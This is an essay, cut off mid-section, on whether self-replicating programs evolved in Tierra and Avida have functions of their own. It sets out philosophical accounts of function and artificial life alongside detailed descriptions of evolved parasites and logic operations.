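# Whether digitally evolved organisms have intrinsic functions

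## The question and the argument behind it

A digital organism is a program in a computer's memory that copies itself, with errors, and competes with other programs for memory or processor time. The two best-known systems are Tierra, which the evolutionary biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, and Avida, which other researchers built a few years later on Tierra's model. An experimenter usually starts a run with a single self-copying program, the ancestor, and leaves it to multiply. Copying errors produce variants, some variants leave more copies than others, and after enough generations the memory holds programs with abilities that nobody wrote. When biologists find such abilities in animals, they speak of functions, as when they say that the heart is for pumping blood. It is less clear whether the abilities of these programs have functions in the same sense, or only functions derived from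 the people who built the system.

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) describes runs in which one such ability appeared. The ancestor program had 80 instructions, including code that did the copying and a call that sent the processor to that code. Some of its descendants had only 45 instructions and no copying code. They still had the call, which now reached the copying code of any neighbour close enough in memory, and that code copied them. Ray named these descendants parasites.

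In the ancestor, the call is for finding the program's own copying code, because Ray wrote it to do that. In the parasite, the call does something Ray did not plan, since he designed no ability into the ancestor beyond self-replication. The call might now have the function of getting the parasite copied by its neighbours, since a parasite whose call fails leaves no descendants. It might instead have no function, being a leftover in a broken program that happens to land somewhere useful. Or, since Ray ran Tierra to see diversity arise, perhaps parasites are for that, much as a laboratory fruit fly is for research. This last answer bases the call's function on Ray's purposes, whereas the first bases it on a history of copying, whatever Ray had in mind.

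### Models of life and instances of life

The idea that programs might have purposes of their own comes largely from researchers who regarded them as living things. In *Studying Artificial Life with Cellular Automata*, Christopher Langton (1986), the computer scientist who coined the phrase "artificial life", raised the possibility that life could emerge from "artificial molecules" inside a computer. The philosopher Eric Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, quotes Langton's hope of building computer models close enough to living things to "become examples of life themselves". In *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, a decade after his manifesto for the field, Langton gave the name "Strong Claim" to the view that researchers will eventually create real life, "incarnated in machines of our own fabrication".

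Unlike Langton, who wrote about what would eventually happen, Ray wrote about work he had already begun. His aim with Tierra was to "synthesize rather than simulate life", and in *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* (1993) he described the products of evolution in a computer as "not models of life, but independent instances of life".

Weak artificial life is the far more modest claim that programs of this kind are useful models. They may give biologists new ways to study living things, including kinds of organism that nobody has ever found. Olson calls this claim perfectly respectable, but it has no consequences for the question about functions. In a model of a mosquito population, a number in memory stands for a mosquito, and if anything has a function, it is the real mosquito's wing. Strong artificial life is the claim that some artificial systems are alive, which might allow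 the program itself to have functions. Olson also uses "strong" for claims about test-tube creatures and robots, and calls the narrower claim that programming alone can produce an organism "Computer-Generated Life". Tierra falls under that narrower claim. The program, not the machine that runs it, is what might be alive. Langton, in *Artificial Life*, expected that computers themselves would not be alive but would support "informational universes" with a biochemistry of their own.

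Ray calls a system a simulation if its data represent something else, such as trees, and an instantiation if they do not. This is a weak test for life, since a memory chip full of random bits represents nothing either. His other criterion matters more, and in 1991 it had two parts. A living system replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, and synthetic life should evolve structures that its creator neither built in nor foresaw. The parasites fit that description well. By 1993 Ray had softened the criterion and was content to look for a genuine instance of any one property peculiar to life, such as evolution. He regarded the question of whether to call the system alive as largely semantic.

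The softer position is enough to raise the question of functions. If the parasites really did evolve by natural selection, then selection may have done for their traits whatever it does for the traits of animals. A reader who doesn't consider 45 instructions alive can still ask what the call in their code is for.

### What observers contribute

The philosopher John Searle offers a reason to doubt that anything in a computer could have a function of its own. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) describes an object in front of him. It has a certain mass and is partly wood and partly metal, whatever anyone thinks of it. It is also a screwdriver, but only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. Searle calls the mass an intrinsic feature and being a screwdriver an observer-relative one. His "observers" include makers, designers, owners, buyers and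 sellers. Anyone who denies that the object is a screwdriver is mistaken, so observer-relative features are not just matters of opinion. As a rough test of whether a feature is intrinsic, Searle suggests asking whether it could exist if there had never been any human beings or other sentient creatures.

He then applies the distinction to functions and concludes that no function is intrinsic. The heart pumps blood, and the pumping helps keep the animal alive. Both are intrinsic facts. But for Searle, calling pumping the heart's *function* places these facts within a set of values that we hold, above all survival. If people thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, they would say that the heart's function is to thump, and would think a noisy heart better than a quiet one, while still agreeing with us on the causal facts.

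Searle expected many biologists and philosophers of biology to reject his general thesis that functions are observer-relative. If he is right, the parasite's call has no observer-independent function, but neither does any heart, and the reason has nothing to do with computers. If he is wrong and hearts do have such functions, anyone who denies them to evolved programs must identify a difference between a program and a heart. Searle's separate claim that computation is itself observer-relative may provide one, but his general thesis does not, because it applies equally to programs and hearts.

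### Three senses of "intrinsic"

Calling a function intrinsic can mean any of three things. The function may be *observer-independent*, so that the thing has it whether or not anyone ascribes it. It may be *original*, which means it does not come from the purposes of another agent, as the *derived* function of a can opener does. Or it may be an *own-good* function, one that serves the good of the thing that has it.

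The dairy cow shows that a function can be intrinsic in one sense without clearly being intrinsic in others. Farmers bred dairy cows to give far more milk than a calf could drink. Suppose the high yield has its function because of this breeding, in which cows that gave more milk left more descendants because of the milk. The function is then observer-independent, because it depends on a fact about past herds that would remain true even if every farmer vanished and nobody remembered dairying. It is much less clear whether the function is original, since it was the farmers who wanted the milk. The surplus also does not benefit the cow herself.

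In Searle's own example, a stone on a desk is a paperweight because someone uses it as one. When the owner throws it back into the garden, it stops being a paperweight, although nothing in the stone has changed. Being a paperweight *consists in* someone's use or regard. The farmers' intentions, by contrast, *caused* the cow's yield by determining which animals bred over many generations, but the yield does not consist in anything that farmers think or want. A farmer who ate his poor milkers out of hunger, with no plan for the herd, might have ended up with much the same animals.

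Searle's screwdriver example illustrates this difference, since he lists the composition of the metal among the intrinsic features even though somebody made the alloy on purpose. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, a paper critical of Searle, makes a related distinction. Designers impose their intentions on an artefact in one sense when they intentionally bring about its shape and size. The paper separates this from the claim that being an artefact is observer-relative, which it finds either false or trivial. The rough test of imagining a world without sentient creatures can mislead here. Without people there would be no dairy cows, screwdriver alloys or Tierra, but that only shows that people caused them.

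So the functions of Tierra's programs are not observer-relative just because people built Tierra. They may still not be original, because a trait can owe its function to somebody's purposes even when that function no longer depends on what anyone thinks.

Langton recognised that origins matter here, and he distinguished two senses of "make". When an outside agent puts separate pieces together, the product's purpose derives from the agent's. When a thing makes more of itself by division and growth, its purpose is its own. Langton believed that people can make things in the first sense that will go on to make themselves in the second, and that will "gain their own purposeful mechanisms via an autonomous evolutionary process". He cited a religious precedent, in which God assembles the first creatures and the creatures then breed. This precedent does not fully support his claim, because on the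 religious view the creatures are alive but, as Langton himself observes, their purpose still derives from God's. The dairy cow raises the same difficulty, since she too comes from a long line of births. His claim therefore depends on his appeal to Darwin, who explained how purpose could enter biology with no earlier purpose behind it. It remains to be shown that this explanation still applies when somebody has written the rules under which the organisms evolve.

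The philosopher Mark Bedau also shifts between senses of "intrinsic" in his survey of the field, *Artificial Life*. He writes that what the agents in artificial-life models do has "an intrinsic meaning regardless of human interpretation", because their actions directly affect their well-being. His conclusion is about observer-independence, but his reason is about the agents' own good, and the two need not go together. For example, an instruction can affect how many copies a program leaves, whether or not anyone is observing it, even if nothing ever goes well or badly for the program.

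### Three accounts of function

Philosophers also disagree about what gives a trait a function in the first place.

On the *selected-effects* account, a trait's function is the effect for which past selection favoured it. Hearts are for pumping because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, which is why animals have hearts today.

On the *causal-role* account, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, regardless of how the part came about. The heart's function is to pump when the capacity being explained is circulating blood, and to thump when it is producing the sounds a doctor listens for.

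On the *organisational* account, a part's function is its contribution to a system that maintains itself and thereby maintains the part. The heart's pumping counts as a function because it keeps the body alive, and the body in turn feeds and repairs the heart.

### The argument

The case for saying that evolved programs have functions of their own relies on the selected-effects account. It runs as follows.

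1. Evolved programs are real things, and not just a way of reading what a computer does.
2. Some of their traits exist because of what those traits did in the programs' ancestors.
3. A trait that exists for that reason has a function.
4. Neither the experimenter's rewards nor the designed substrate (the machine, instruction set and rules in which the programs run) makes that function a borrowed one.

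Some would add a further claim:

5. The function serves the program's own good.

If (1) to (3) are true, some traits of evolved programs have observer-independent functions. Showing that those functions are also original requires (4). Claim (5) does not follow from the others, so one can accept (1) to (4) and still think that nothing is good or bad for a program.

Premise (1) has to come first because something that is only an interpretation of what a machine is doing has no ancestors and inherits nothing. Olson imagines an enthusiast who points to a pulsating image on a monitor and says that it is alive. The enthusiast could be referring to a piece of hardware, an electrical process or an abstract pattern of information, which are very different candidates for having a trait.

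Premise (2) is a claim about history, so it can be true of some traits and false of others. Among Tierra's parasites, its truth can also depend on the generation. The first parasite in a line arose from a copying error, and the call had never reached a neighbour's code in any of its ancestors. If the call had a selected function at all, it was the old one of finding the program's own copying code, which it could no longer perform. Reaching a neighbour's code could be the call's function only in later generations, when parasites existed because the call had done this in their ancestors.

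Searle objects to premise (3), for hearts as much as for programs. He considers Larry Wright's definition, on which the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there, and poses a dilemma. If a definition mentions only causes, nothing in it is distinctively functional. If it treats survival as valuable, the function is observer-relative again. Someone who prefers a different account of function would replace both (2) and (3). The causal-role account easily gives the call a function, because the call clearly contributes to copying, but the account may be too permissive, because the instructions that Ray wrote by hand contribute too. The organisational account is more demanding because it requires the program to maintain itself, and a critic may reply that the computer does the maintaining.

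Premise (4) combines a worry about rewards chosen by the experimenter with a worry about the design of the system itself. In many Avida experiments, the experimenter lists certain calculations and gives extra processor time to programs that perform them, which looks much like breeding cows for milk. Tierra has no such list, and its programs compete only for memory and processor time. But somebody designed the substrate in both systems, and Ray gave Tierra a machine language meant to be evolvable, because in the languages of real computers almost any random change breaks a program. A critic can therefore drop the complaint about rewards for Tierra and still hold that every function there traces back to Ray.

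As for (5), the call gets the parasite copied, and its copies get copied too, which explains why there are so many parasites. It does not yet show that any parasite benefits from the call. A defender of (5) has to explain what it would mean for a string of 45 instructions to be better off.

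## How Tierra and Avida work and what evolved in them

Researchers can read every instruction of an evolved program and, in some runs, trace its ancestors one by one. They can therefore say fairly precisely what a piece of code does and whether anybody wrote it. These facts bear on premise (2), about what a trait did in earlier generations, and premise (4), about what the designers contributed.

### Tierra's virtual computer

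Tierra is a program that simulates a computer that has never existed as hardware. Ray chose this approach partly for safety. Programs that evolved in a real computer's machine code might become viruses that are hard to eradicate, whereas in Tierra they are only data, no more dangerous than a text file. Simulating the computer also let him design its language to suit evolution.

Each program in Tierra has its own processor, with a few registers (slots that each hold one number), a small stack for storing numbers temporarily, and an instruction pointer, which holds the memory address of the next instruction. The processor carries out that instruction, moves the pointer forward by one, and repeats. Some instructions instead make the pointer jump to another address, and much of what evolved in Tierra depends on these jumps.

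Tierra's language has 32 instructions. Ray wanted a number of the same order as in the genetic code, where 64 three-letter "words" of DNA specify 20 amino acids. Ordinary machine languages are effectively much larger, because most of their instructions include a number, such as an address, that can also mutate. The language of Core War, a game in which programs try to destroy one another, has ten instructions, but about 10¹¹ if each combination of instruction and numbers is counted separately. Tierra's instructions include no numbers, so a program has to make the number 4 by setting a register to zero, flipping the last bit to get 1, and doubling twice.

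A jump in such a language cannot specify the address it leads to. Ray took his solution from molecular biology, where molecules interact because their surfaces fit together. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when executed, and they can be written as 0 and 1. Ray calls patterns of these instructions templates. If the template 0001 follows a jump, the system searches memory in both directions for the nearest complementary template, 1110, and moves the pointer to the end of it. If there is no match within a set distance, generally 200 to 400 instructions, the jump fails and counts as an error.

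All the programs share one block of memory, the "soup", which holds about 60,000 instructions. Only the program itself can write to its own part of the soup and to one further part that it can request for an offspring. But any program can read and run the code of any other. Ray compares this to a semi-permeable cell membrane.

Tierra allocates processor time through a circular queue called the slicer, which lets each program in turn execute a small number of instructions. The experimenter decides how that number depends on a program's length. If every program gets the same number, short programs have an advantage because they have less to copy. If the number is proportional to length, size makes no difference, and if it grows faster than length, long programs have the advantage. The experimenter can therefore favour short or long programs even though Tierra has no list of rewards.

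Another queue, the reaper, removes programs once the soup is about 80 per cent full. Newborn programs join at the bottom, and the reaper kills whichever program is at the top by freeing its memory and taking away its processor. A program moves up a place when it makes an error and down a place when it succeeds at either of two instructions that are hard to execute without error. Badly flawed programs therefore die early, though the risk of death also rises with age. A dead program's code stays in the soup until another program overwrites it.

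Ray built in three sources of variation. The system flips a random bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips a bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. Instructions also occasionally misfire, so that an instruction to add one sometimes adds two or nothing. A fourth source, which Ray had not built in, came from some parasites that copy sloppily and move pieces of code between programs. This can keep evolution going even with the mutation rate at zero. Ray had not worked out the mechanism, but he thought these parasites probably run dead or half-copied code as readily as live code.

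### One replication of the ancestor

Ray first wrote the ancestor to debug the simulator. Of its 80 instructions, 48 do nothing except serve as templates. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1992) includes a commented listing of the ancestor, which readers can use to follow one replication from start to finish.

1. The program makes the number 4, which is the length of a template, and searches backwards for the pattern 1111, which marks its beginning. The search returns the address just after the marker, so the program subtracts 4 to get its own starting address.
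2. It searches forwards for the pattern 1110, which marks its end, and subtracts the starting address from the end address to get its length, 80.
3. It requests a free block of 80 places for its offspring.
4. It calls its copy procedure, a stretch of code that begins with the template 1100. The processor stores the address it was at, so that it can return there later.
5. The copy procedure copies one instruction into the new block, takes one off the count of instructions still to copy, and checks whether the count has reached zero. If not, it moves on to the next address in both blocks and jumps back to copy another instruction.
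6. When the count reaches zero, the processor returns to the code after the call and executes an instruction named DIVIDE. The offspring gets its own processor and a place in both queues, and the parent loses the right to write in the offspring's block.
7. The parent goes back to step 3. It does not measure itself again, because its address and length are still in its registers.

The first replication takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813. Step 5 takes most of that time because its loop executes ten instructions for every one it copies. A mutant with a shorter genome or a quicker loop can therefore replicate in much less time. Left alone, the ancestor and its descendants fill the soup to the 80 per cent mark after about 400,000 instructions. There are then roughly 375 of them, and the reaper starts killing organisms.

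### Parasites, resistant hosts and hyper-parasites

A single flipped bit can produce the 45-instruction parasite. Instruction 42 of the ancestor belongs to the template 1100, which marks the copy procedure. Flipping the instruction's last bit changes the template to 1110, which marks the program's end. The mutant's search for its end then stops about halfway through the program, so it calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions into its offspring. The offspring has the code for measuring itself, requesting memory, calling the copy procedure and dividing, but lacks the copying loop.

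When the call finds a neighbour's 1100 template, the parasite's processor runs the neighbour's copying loop. Its registers still hold the parasite's address and length, so the loop copies the parasite. The processor then returns to the parasite's own code, and the parasite divides in the usual way. This uses none of the host's processor time, and the parasite harms the host only by competing with it.

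The parasite has 45 instructions to copy, while the host has 80. At ten steps per instruction, the parasite saves about 350 steps per offspring, a large advantage when every program gets turns of the same length. The advantage depends on how common hosts are. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are out of range of any copying code, so their calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and they die. The hosts then recover. Ray found that the two populations rise and fall in the same kind of cycle that ecologists describe for predators and prey.

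Some programs 79 instructions long resisted parasites. Ray tested one type by placing a single 45-instruction parasite between two copies of it. The parasite reproduced a little and then quickly disappeared, whereas in the same test with the ancestor, parasite and host coexisted indefinitely. In runs where Ray did not intervene, 79-instruction programs sometimes dominated for long periods while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite did spread. It descended directly from the 45-instruction type, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. Ray tried fourteen other 51-instruction parasites against the same host, and none could invade. He does not explain how the hosts resisted parasites or how the successful parasite overcame that resistance, so the evidence for these two adaptations comes from which programs can coexist, not from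 their code.

He does give a mechanism for the hyper-parasites. One of them is 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, and differs from it in 19 of them. Two of these changes matter when a parasite's processor enters the hyper-parasite's copying code. First, the copy procedure jumps back into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the caller, so the parasite's processor never gets back to the parasite. Second, the hyper-parasite measures itself again after every replication, which puts its own address and length into the registers of whichever processor is running the code. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

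Re-measuring requires a program to execute extra instructions. In the ancestor, measuring accounts for the 26 extra instructions of the first replication. A program with no parasites nearby does not benefit from re-measuring, but where parasites are common, it lets the hyper-parasite use extra processors. In Ray's runs, the hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

With the parasites gone, the soup contained mostly close relatives, and programs appeared that could replicate only in groups. Ray calls these programs social. One type, 61 instructions long, jumps to a template at the end of a genome when it should go back to measuring itself. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the instruction pointer lands in that neighbour's tail and runs on into the beginning of the original program. Without such a neighbour, replication fails. Ray thinks selection favoured this arrangement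 because it allows shorter templates and so shorter programs. Programs that Ray calls cheaters, one of them only 27 instructions long, then spread by lying between two social programs and capturing the pointer as it passed.

### Shorter and faster programs

Other changes made copying faster without involving a neighbour. In long runs that favoured small size, programs shrank to a limit of 22, 27 or 30 instructions, depending on the run. A program of 22 instructions can replicate by itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor.

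Ray found the most elaborate case in one of the programs that survived at the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions. Its copying loop used a technique that human programmers call unrolling. In the ancestor's loop, some steps copy an instruction, reduce the count, and advance the two addresses. The other steps are overhead, which check whether the count is zero and jump back. The evolved program repeats the first group of steps three times before each check and jump. Each pass takes 18 steps, or six per instruction copied, compared with ten in the ancestor.

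The figure would have been five but for another adaptation. The program's genome has 36 instructions, but it requests 72 places of memory for each offspring by doubling its measured length first. In that run, processor time was proportional to the size of a program's block, so the empty half of the block doubled its share. The doubled number also serves as the count of instructions left to copy, so the loop has to reduce the count by two for every instruction copied. Five instructions in the loop each subtract one, and a sixth flips the last bit of the count, which also subtracts one because that bit is always 1 at that point. The loop also contains a jump that Ray labels "junk".

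Ray remarked that no human would write the code like this, "unless perhaps very intoxicated". Its parts depend closely on each other, and he wondered how random bit flips could have produced such an arrangement. His results do not answer that, because he looked at the program at the end of the run and had not studied the run in detail. It is clear what the loop does, but not in what order its parts appeared or what each did at the time.

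### Avida

Avida's designers kept Tierra's self-copying programs, imperfect copying and template-based jumps, but changed the environment the programs run in. Each program has its own memory, so it cannot access a neighbour's code the way Tierra's parasites do. The programs occupy a grid, with one in each cell. When a program divides, its offspring is placed at random in one of the eight adjacent cells or the parent's own cell, replacing whatever was there. Avida has no reaper because these replacements already remove programs.

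In Avida, processor time serves as energy, and each unit lets a program execute one instruction. A program receives time in proportion to its length, which removes the bias towards short programs. It can multiply its share by performing logical operations. The program takes in 32-bit strings, processes them and outputs another string. If all 32 bits of the output are correct for one of the listed operations, the program runs faster from then on. It can earn each reward only once in its life. Avida checks only the output, not how the program produced it.

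In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used nine operations. Each works separately on every pair of bits, one from string A and one from string B.

| Operation | Output bit is 1 when | Fewest NAND steps | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the bit of a single input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the two bits are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both bits are 1 | 2 | 4 |
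| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 (or the reverse) | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one bit is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 (or the reverse) | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both bits are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the bits differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the bits are the same | 5 | 32 |

NAND is the only logical operation among Avida's 26 instructions, so a program can perform the others only by combining NAND steps. The reward for each operation is 2 to the power of the smallest number of NAND steps it requires, and the rewards multiply together. A program that performs all nine operations receives 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) times the processor time of an equally long program that performs none.

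Lenski and colleagues call these operations "logic functions". "Function" here means a rule that assigns an output to each input, as in mathematics, so the term leaves open whether the code that carries out the rule has a function in the biologist's sense.

### Building EQU out of NAND

Suppose the inputs to EQU are two four-bit strings, A = 1100 and B = 1010. They agree in the first and last places, so the correct answer is 1001. NAND gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else.

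1. A NAND B gives 0111. Call this N.
2. A NAND N gives 1011.
3. B NAND N gives 1101.
4. The results of steps 2 and 3, put through NAND, give 0110. This is XOR, which marks the places where A and B differ.
5. That result NAND itself gives 1001, which is EQU.

The program has to keep A, B and N available because it uses each more than once, and moving strings between registers takes further instructions. The shortest EQU program that Lenski and colleagues wrote by hand had 19 instructions and could not replicate. A mutation that removes any of the five steps makes the final answer wrong. But the code for the earlier steps can be useful before the program can perform EQU, because the first step is NAND and the fourth is XOR, and a program gains processor time by outputting either result.

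### The evolution of EQU

The 2003 experiment tested whether EQU would evolve in programs that could at first only replicate. The researchers wrote an ancestor of 50 instructions. It needed 15 of them to replicate efficiently, and the other 35 were copies of one instruction that did nothing. No single mutation in the ancestor could produce even the simplest of the nine operations. Each population began with 3,600 identical copies, which filled the grid, and ran for about 16,000 generations, counted at the ancestor's rate of replication. Copying errors replaced, inserted or deleted instructions, with an average of 0.225 errors per replication in the ancestor.

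EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations that started from this ancestor with all nine rewards available. In 50 more populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them, even though they tested more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million) because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. These populations had no selection for the simpler operations from which EQU could be built.

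No particular simpler operation was essential to evolving EQU, however. The researchers also ran ten populations under each of the 36 possible ways of removing the rewards for one or two simpler operations. EQU evolved at least once under every arrangement and in 124 of the 360 populations overall.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the steps on the way to EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires complex features to build on simpler ones that are already useful. That is a fair answer if the question is whether selection can produce something complex this way. But the experimenters decided what would be useful, so their reply leaves open whether the resulting functions are borrowed from them.

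Unlike Ray with his unrolled loop, they could reconstruct how the code had arisen. In one population, they traced the most common final program back to the ancestor through every change. The program was 83 instructions long and performed all nine operations. It was 344 steps from the ancestor, where a step is a birth at which the offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness (a program's expected rate of reproduction), 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it.

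Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness only slightly, but two cut it by more than half. One of these was step 110, immediately before EQU appeared, when a mutation destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. Only two programs ever had the resulting genotype. In an offspring of one of them, a further mutation produced EQU but destroyed AND. EQU multiplied processor time by 32 and AND by only 4, so the offspring gained far more processor time than it lost.

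The harmful mutation might have come just before such a valuable one only by chance. To find out, the researchers took the first program that performed EQU and reversed the mutation from step 110. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation that had been so harmful was now necessary for EQU. In four other populations, a harmful mutation also came immediately before EQU evolved, and reversing it eliminated EQU in two of them.

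To find out how much of the code EQU depended on, the researchers took the first program in this lineage to perform it, which had 60 instructions. They replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, and tested what the altered program could still do. Replacing any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU. Of these 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler operations and three for replication. So almost all the instructions EQU needed were in place before the single mutation at step 111, and many of them were already doing something else.

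Across all 23 populations, such replacements identified between 17 and 43 instructions that EQU required. The lowest count is below the handwritten program's 19. Lenski and colleagues found that the evolved program with 17 contained some redundant code, so replacing one instruction at a time missed some of the instructions it used.

EQU's persistence matters as much for premise (2) as its origin. Many mutations could have destroyed EQU, since a change to any of the 35 instructions could disable it. It nevertheless lasted until the end of the run, because programs that lost it ran so much more slowly that selection eliminated them. The reward for EQU was also usually what made the mutation that produced it beneficial. In 20 of the 23 populations, that mutation would have lowered fitness without the reward, often because it disrupted other operations or slowed replication.

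### What people wrote and what arose in the runs

In Tierra, Ray wrote the instruction set, the rules for matching templates, the memory protection, the two queues, the sources of mutation and the ancestor. Tierra's documentation (1998) concedes that little about the original virtual computer was well designed apart from what made it evolvable. Ray did not write the parasites, resistant hosts, hyper-parasites or unrolled loops, which evolved. He did make one pair of programs that might look evolved. He cut the ancestor into two overlapping parts of 46 and 64 instructions, neither of which could replicate without the other. He did not know whether such partnerships had ever evolved.

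A new trait can arise with very little new code. The 45-instruction parasite differs from the first 45 instructions of the ancestor by a single bit, so Ray wrote 44 of its instructions, including the call. The call has a new effect in the parasite only because Ray let programs run each other's code. The unrolled loop differs much more from anything he wrote, both in the order of its steps and in how it counts.

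In the 2003 experiment with Avida, researchers wrote the 26 instructions, the rules of the grid, the ancestor and the table of rewards. They put no code for any of the nine operations into the ancestor, although they supplied the NAND instruction and the means of reading and outputting strings. In the lineage they traced, EQU depended on 35 instructions, of which eight came unchanged from the handwritten ancestor and 27 had arisen by mutation. The researchers chose to reward EQU, but they specified none of the code that performed it, which differed between populations.

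### Later systems

Avida has since become a tool for research and teaching. *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* (Dolson and Ofria, 2021) reviews how ecologists have used digital evolution for controlled experiments. The *Avida-ED Lab Book* (Avida-ED Project, 2019) provides exercises for a classroom version of Avida.

Researchers are also building new systems on the same ideas. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) uses large language models to evolve programs for Core War. Ray had described Core War's programs as able to copy themselves but not to evolve. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) presents Tierra and Avida as forerunners and calls Avida's rewards "exogenously defined", meaning they come from outside the evolving population. In its own system, programs must solve tasks together to get energy, and self-replicating programs arise that do not destroy one another.

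In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), the runs began with random programs, without a written ancestor, under pressure to solve mathematical tasks. The same programs evolved both to replicate and to solve the tasks, and this pressure sped up the spread of compact replicators. Some of the code also evolved to take a shorter route when the system was testing a program than when it was pairing the program with another.

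## Whether the evolved programs are real things or a reading of the computer

Researchers say that Ray's parasites multiplied and that Avida's programs descended from a handwritten ancestor. A sceptic can reply that neither thing really happened. A simulated storm produces no real rain, and simulated reproduction may likewise produce no real offspring. If the sceptic is right, premise (1) is false, and only the computer and its users are there to have functions.

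### Symbols and what they stand for

In *Artificial Life: Synthetic Versus Virtual*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1993) asks readers to imagine a computer simulation that correctly predicts the positions of the planets far into the future. Nothing in the computer orbits anything. The computer manipulates physical symbols according to their shapes, and people can interpret those symbols as planets in motion. Harnad thinks virtual life is likewise a system of symbols that we can interpret as living creatures, but that is "no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot". He accepts that people might make real life out of unfamiliar materials, provided it interacts with the world in the relevant ways.

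Langton once put a harder case to Harnad. Suppose programmers encoded the state of the Earth when life began, together with the right evolutionary mechanisms, and the program went on to evolve invertebrates, mammals and finally Langton and Harnad having this conversation. Harnad accepts, for the sake of argument, that every property of the real biosphere would have a counterpart in the program. He still denies that anything in it would be alive because, he argues, the counterparts match the originals only under an interpretation, just as the sentences of a book match the events they describe.

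Harnad grants that the symbols in a computer are physical objects that interact. This matters more for Tierra than for the simulated solar system, because Tierra's programs do not represent anything outside the computer. A parasite can be located in a particular stretch of memory, so the sceptic has to show that this stretch of memory does not really do what Ray said it did.

Whether a computer can carry out a process or only represent it depends on what the process requires. Rain requires water, so no arrangement of symbols is rain. Copying requires only that one thing produce another like it, and symbols can do that as literally as anything else can. Not every population model contains copying in this sense. When a model of mosquitoes raises a number from 100 to 120, it represents twenty births, but nothing in memory has produced twenty more things like itself.

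The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee drew a related distinction between simulating a process, which means representing it in symbols, and realising it, which means carrying it out in some material. Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life*, cites him for the point that improving a simulation never turns it into the real thing. Pattee did not think this settled the matter for computers. Olson quotes him suggesting that the computer's symbolic domain might serve as an organism's environment, since nobody restricts life to environments like the Earth's. Pattee's later work *The Physics of Symbols* lists Tierra among models of life and evolution that disregard elementary physical laws. This is a fair description of Ray's rules, which include no chemistry, but it does not show that the programs are outside physics, because the machine that runs them obeys physical laws.

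### Searle on computation

Searle's objection would apply even to symbols that stand for nothing. His *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* starts from the idea that programs are defined purely formally, without mentioning what a computer is made of. Thompson's *Symbol Grounding* (1997) sets out the core of the argument in four steps.

1. Computation is the manipulation of symbols.
2. Symbols have formal definitions.
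3. A physical state has a given form only under a mapping that an outside observer supplies.
4. Physical systems therefore compute only relative to an observer.

In Searle's view, a person who consciously applies a rule of arithmetic really is computing, while a machine doing the same sum follows no rule and only behaves as if it did. Searle also worries that a loose definition of computation would make almost anything a computer. But according to Preston, a commentator on the argument, Searle thinks the more fundamental problem is that things are symbols only relative to an observer, and a tighter definition of computation would not remove that problem.

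Thompson points out that strong artificial life would then be untenable, because there would be no observer-independent computational medium for anything to live in. If a stretch of memory is a program only because somebody reads it as one, it also has no observer-independent functions as a program. Unlike Searle's general claim that all functions are observer-relative, this objection would still allow the heart to have an observer-independent function.

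Step 3 is partly right, as an example from Avida shows. If a high voltage counts as 1 and a low voltage as 0, a program that receives 1100 and 1010 and outputs 1001 has performed EQU, which marks the places where two strings agree. Under the opposite convention, the same voltages would represent inputs of 0011 and 0101 and an output of 0110, so the program would have performed XOR, the opposite operation. Nothing in the circuits makes either reading the correct one, so whether the program computes EQU or XOR does depend on a convention.

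But Avida's checking code reacts to the voltages, so a program that produces the right ones runs faster under either convention. An opponent of Searle can therefore give up the claim that the program computes EQU in itself, and still claim that it produces a certain physical output and multiplies because of that output.

This reply assumes that two stretches of memory can hold the same pattern without anyone judging them to be the same. Their voltages will never match exactly, but in a digital system, states fall into a limited number of definite types, and small variations within a type don't affect what happens next. As Thompson reads him, Searle appears to admit that being digital in this sense is not observer-relative. If so, two patterns can count as the same because the machine responds to them the same way.

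Thompson goes further and argues that some symbols belong to a physical system in their own right. His example is the genetic code. A triplet of DNA bases specifies an amino acid, and the pairing is arbitrary, since GGC might have specified lysine and AAG glycine. The triplets combine freely and fall into definite types. These are the marks of a formal system, yet no observer assigned the code to the cell. Thompson borrows a test from Pattee to distinguish such cases from codes that people merely read into things. The test requires that a system "read and write its own messages". A cell writes its messages when it copies its DNA and reads them when it makes proteins.

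Tierra passes part of this test. The machine executes a program's code and produces another copy of it, without a person reading or writing anything. But cells also make the proteins that read their DNA, whereas no program in Tierra builds its own processor. Thompson thinks software has no precise analogue of the way DNA is embedded in the cell's chemistry, and he regards this as a difficulty for strong artificial life. It is less of a difficulty for the claim that the programs really descend from one another, since viruses rely on their hosts' machinery to read their genes and biologists still trace real lineages of viruses.

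### Olson's candidates

Even if something in memory has real effects, one can still ask what sort of thing it is. Olson considers the possible answers, assuming the thing is supposed to be a living organism.

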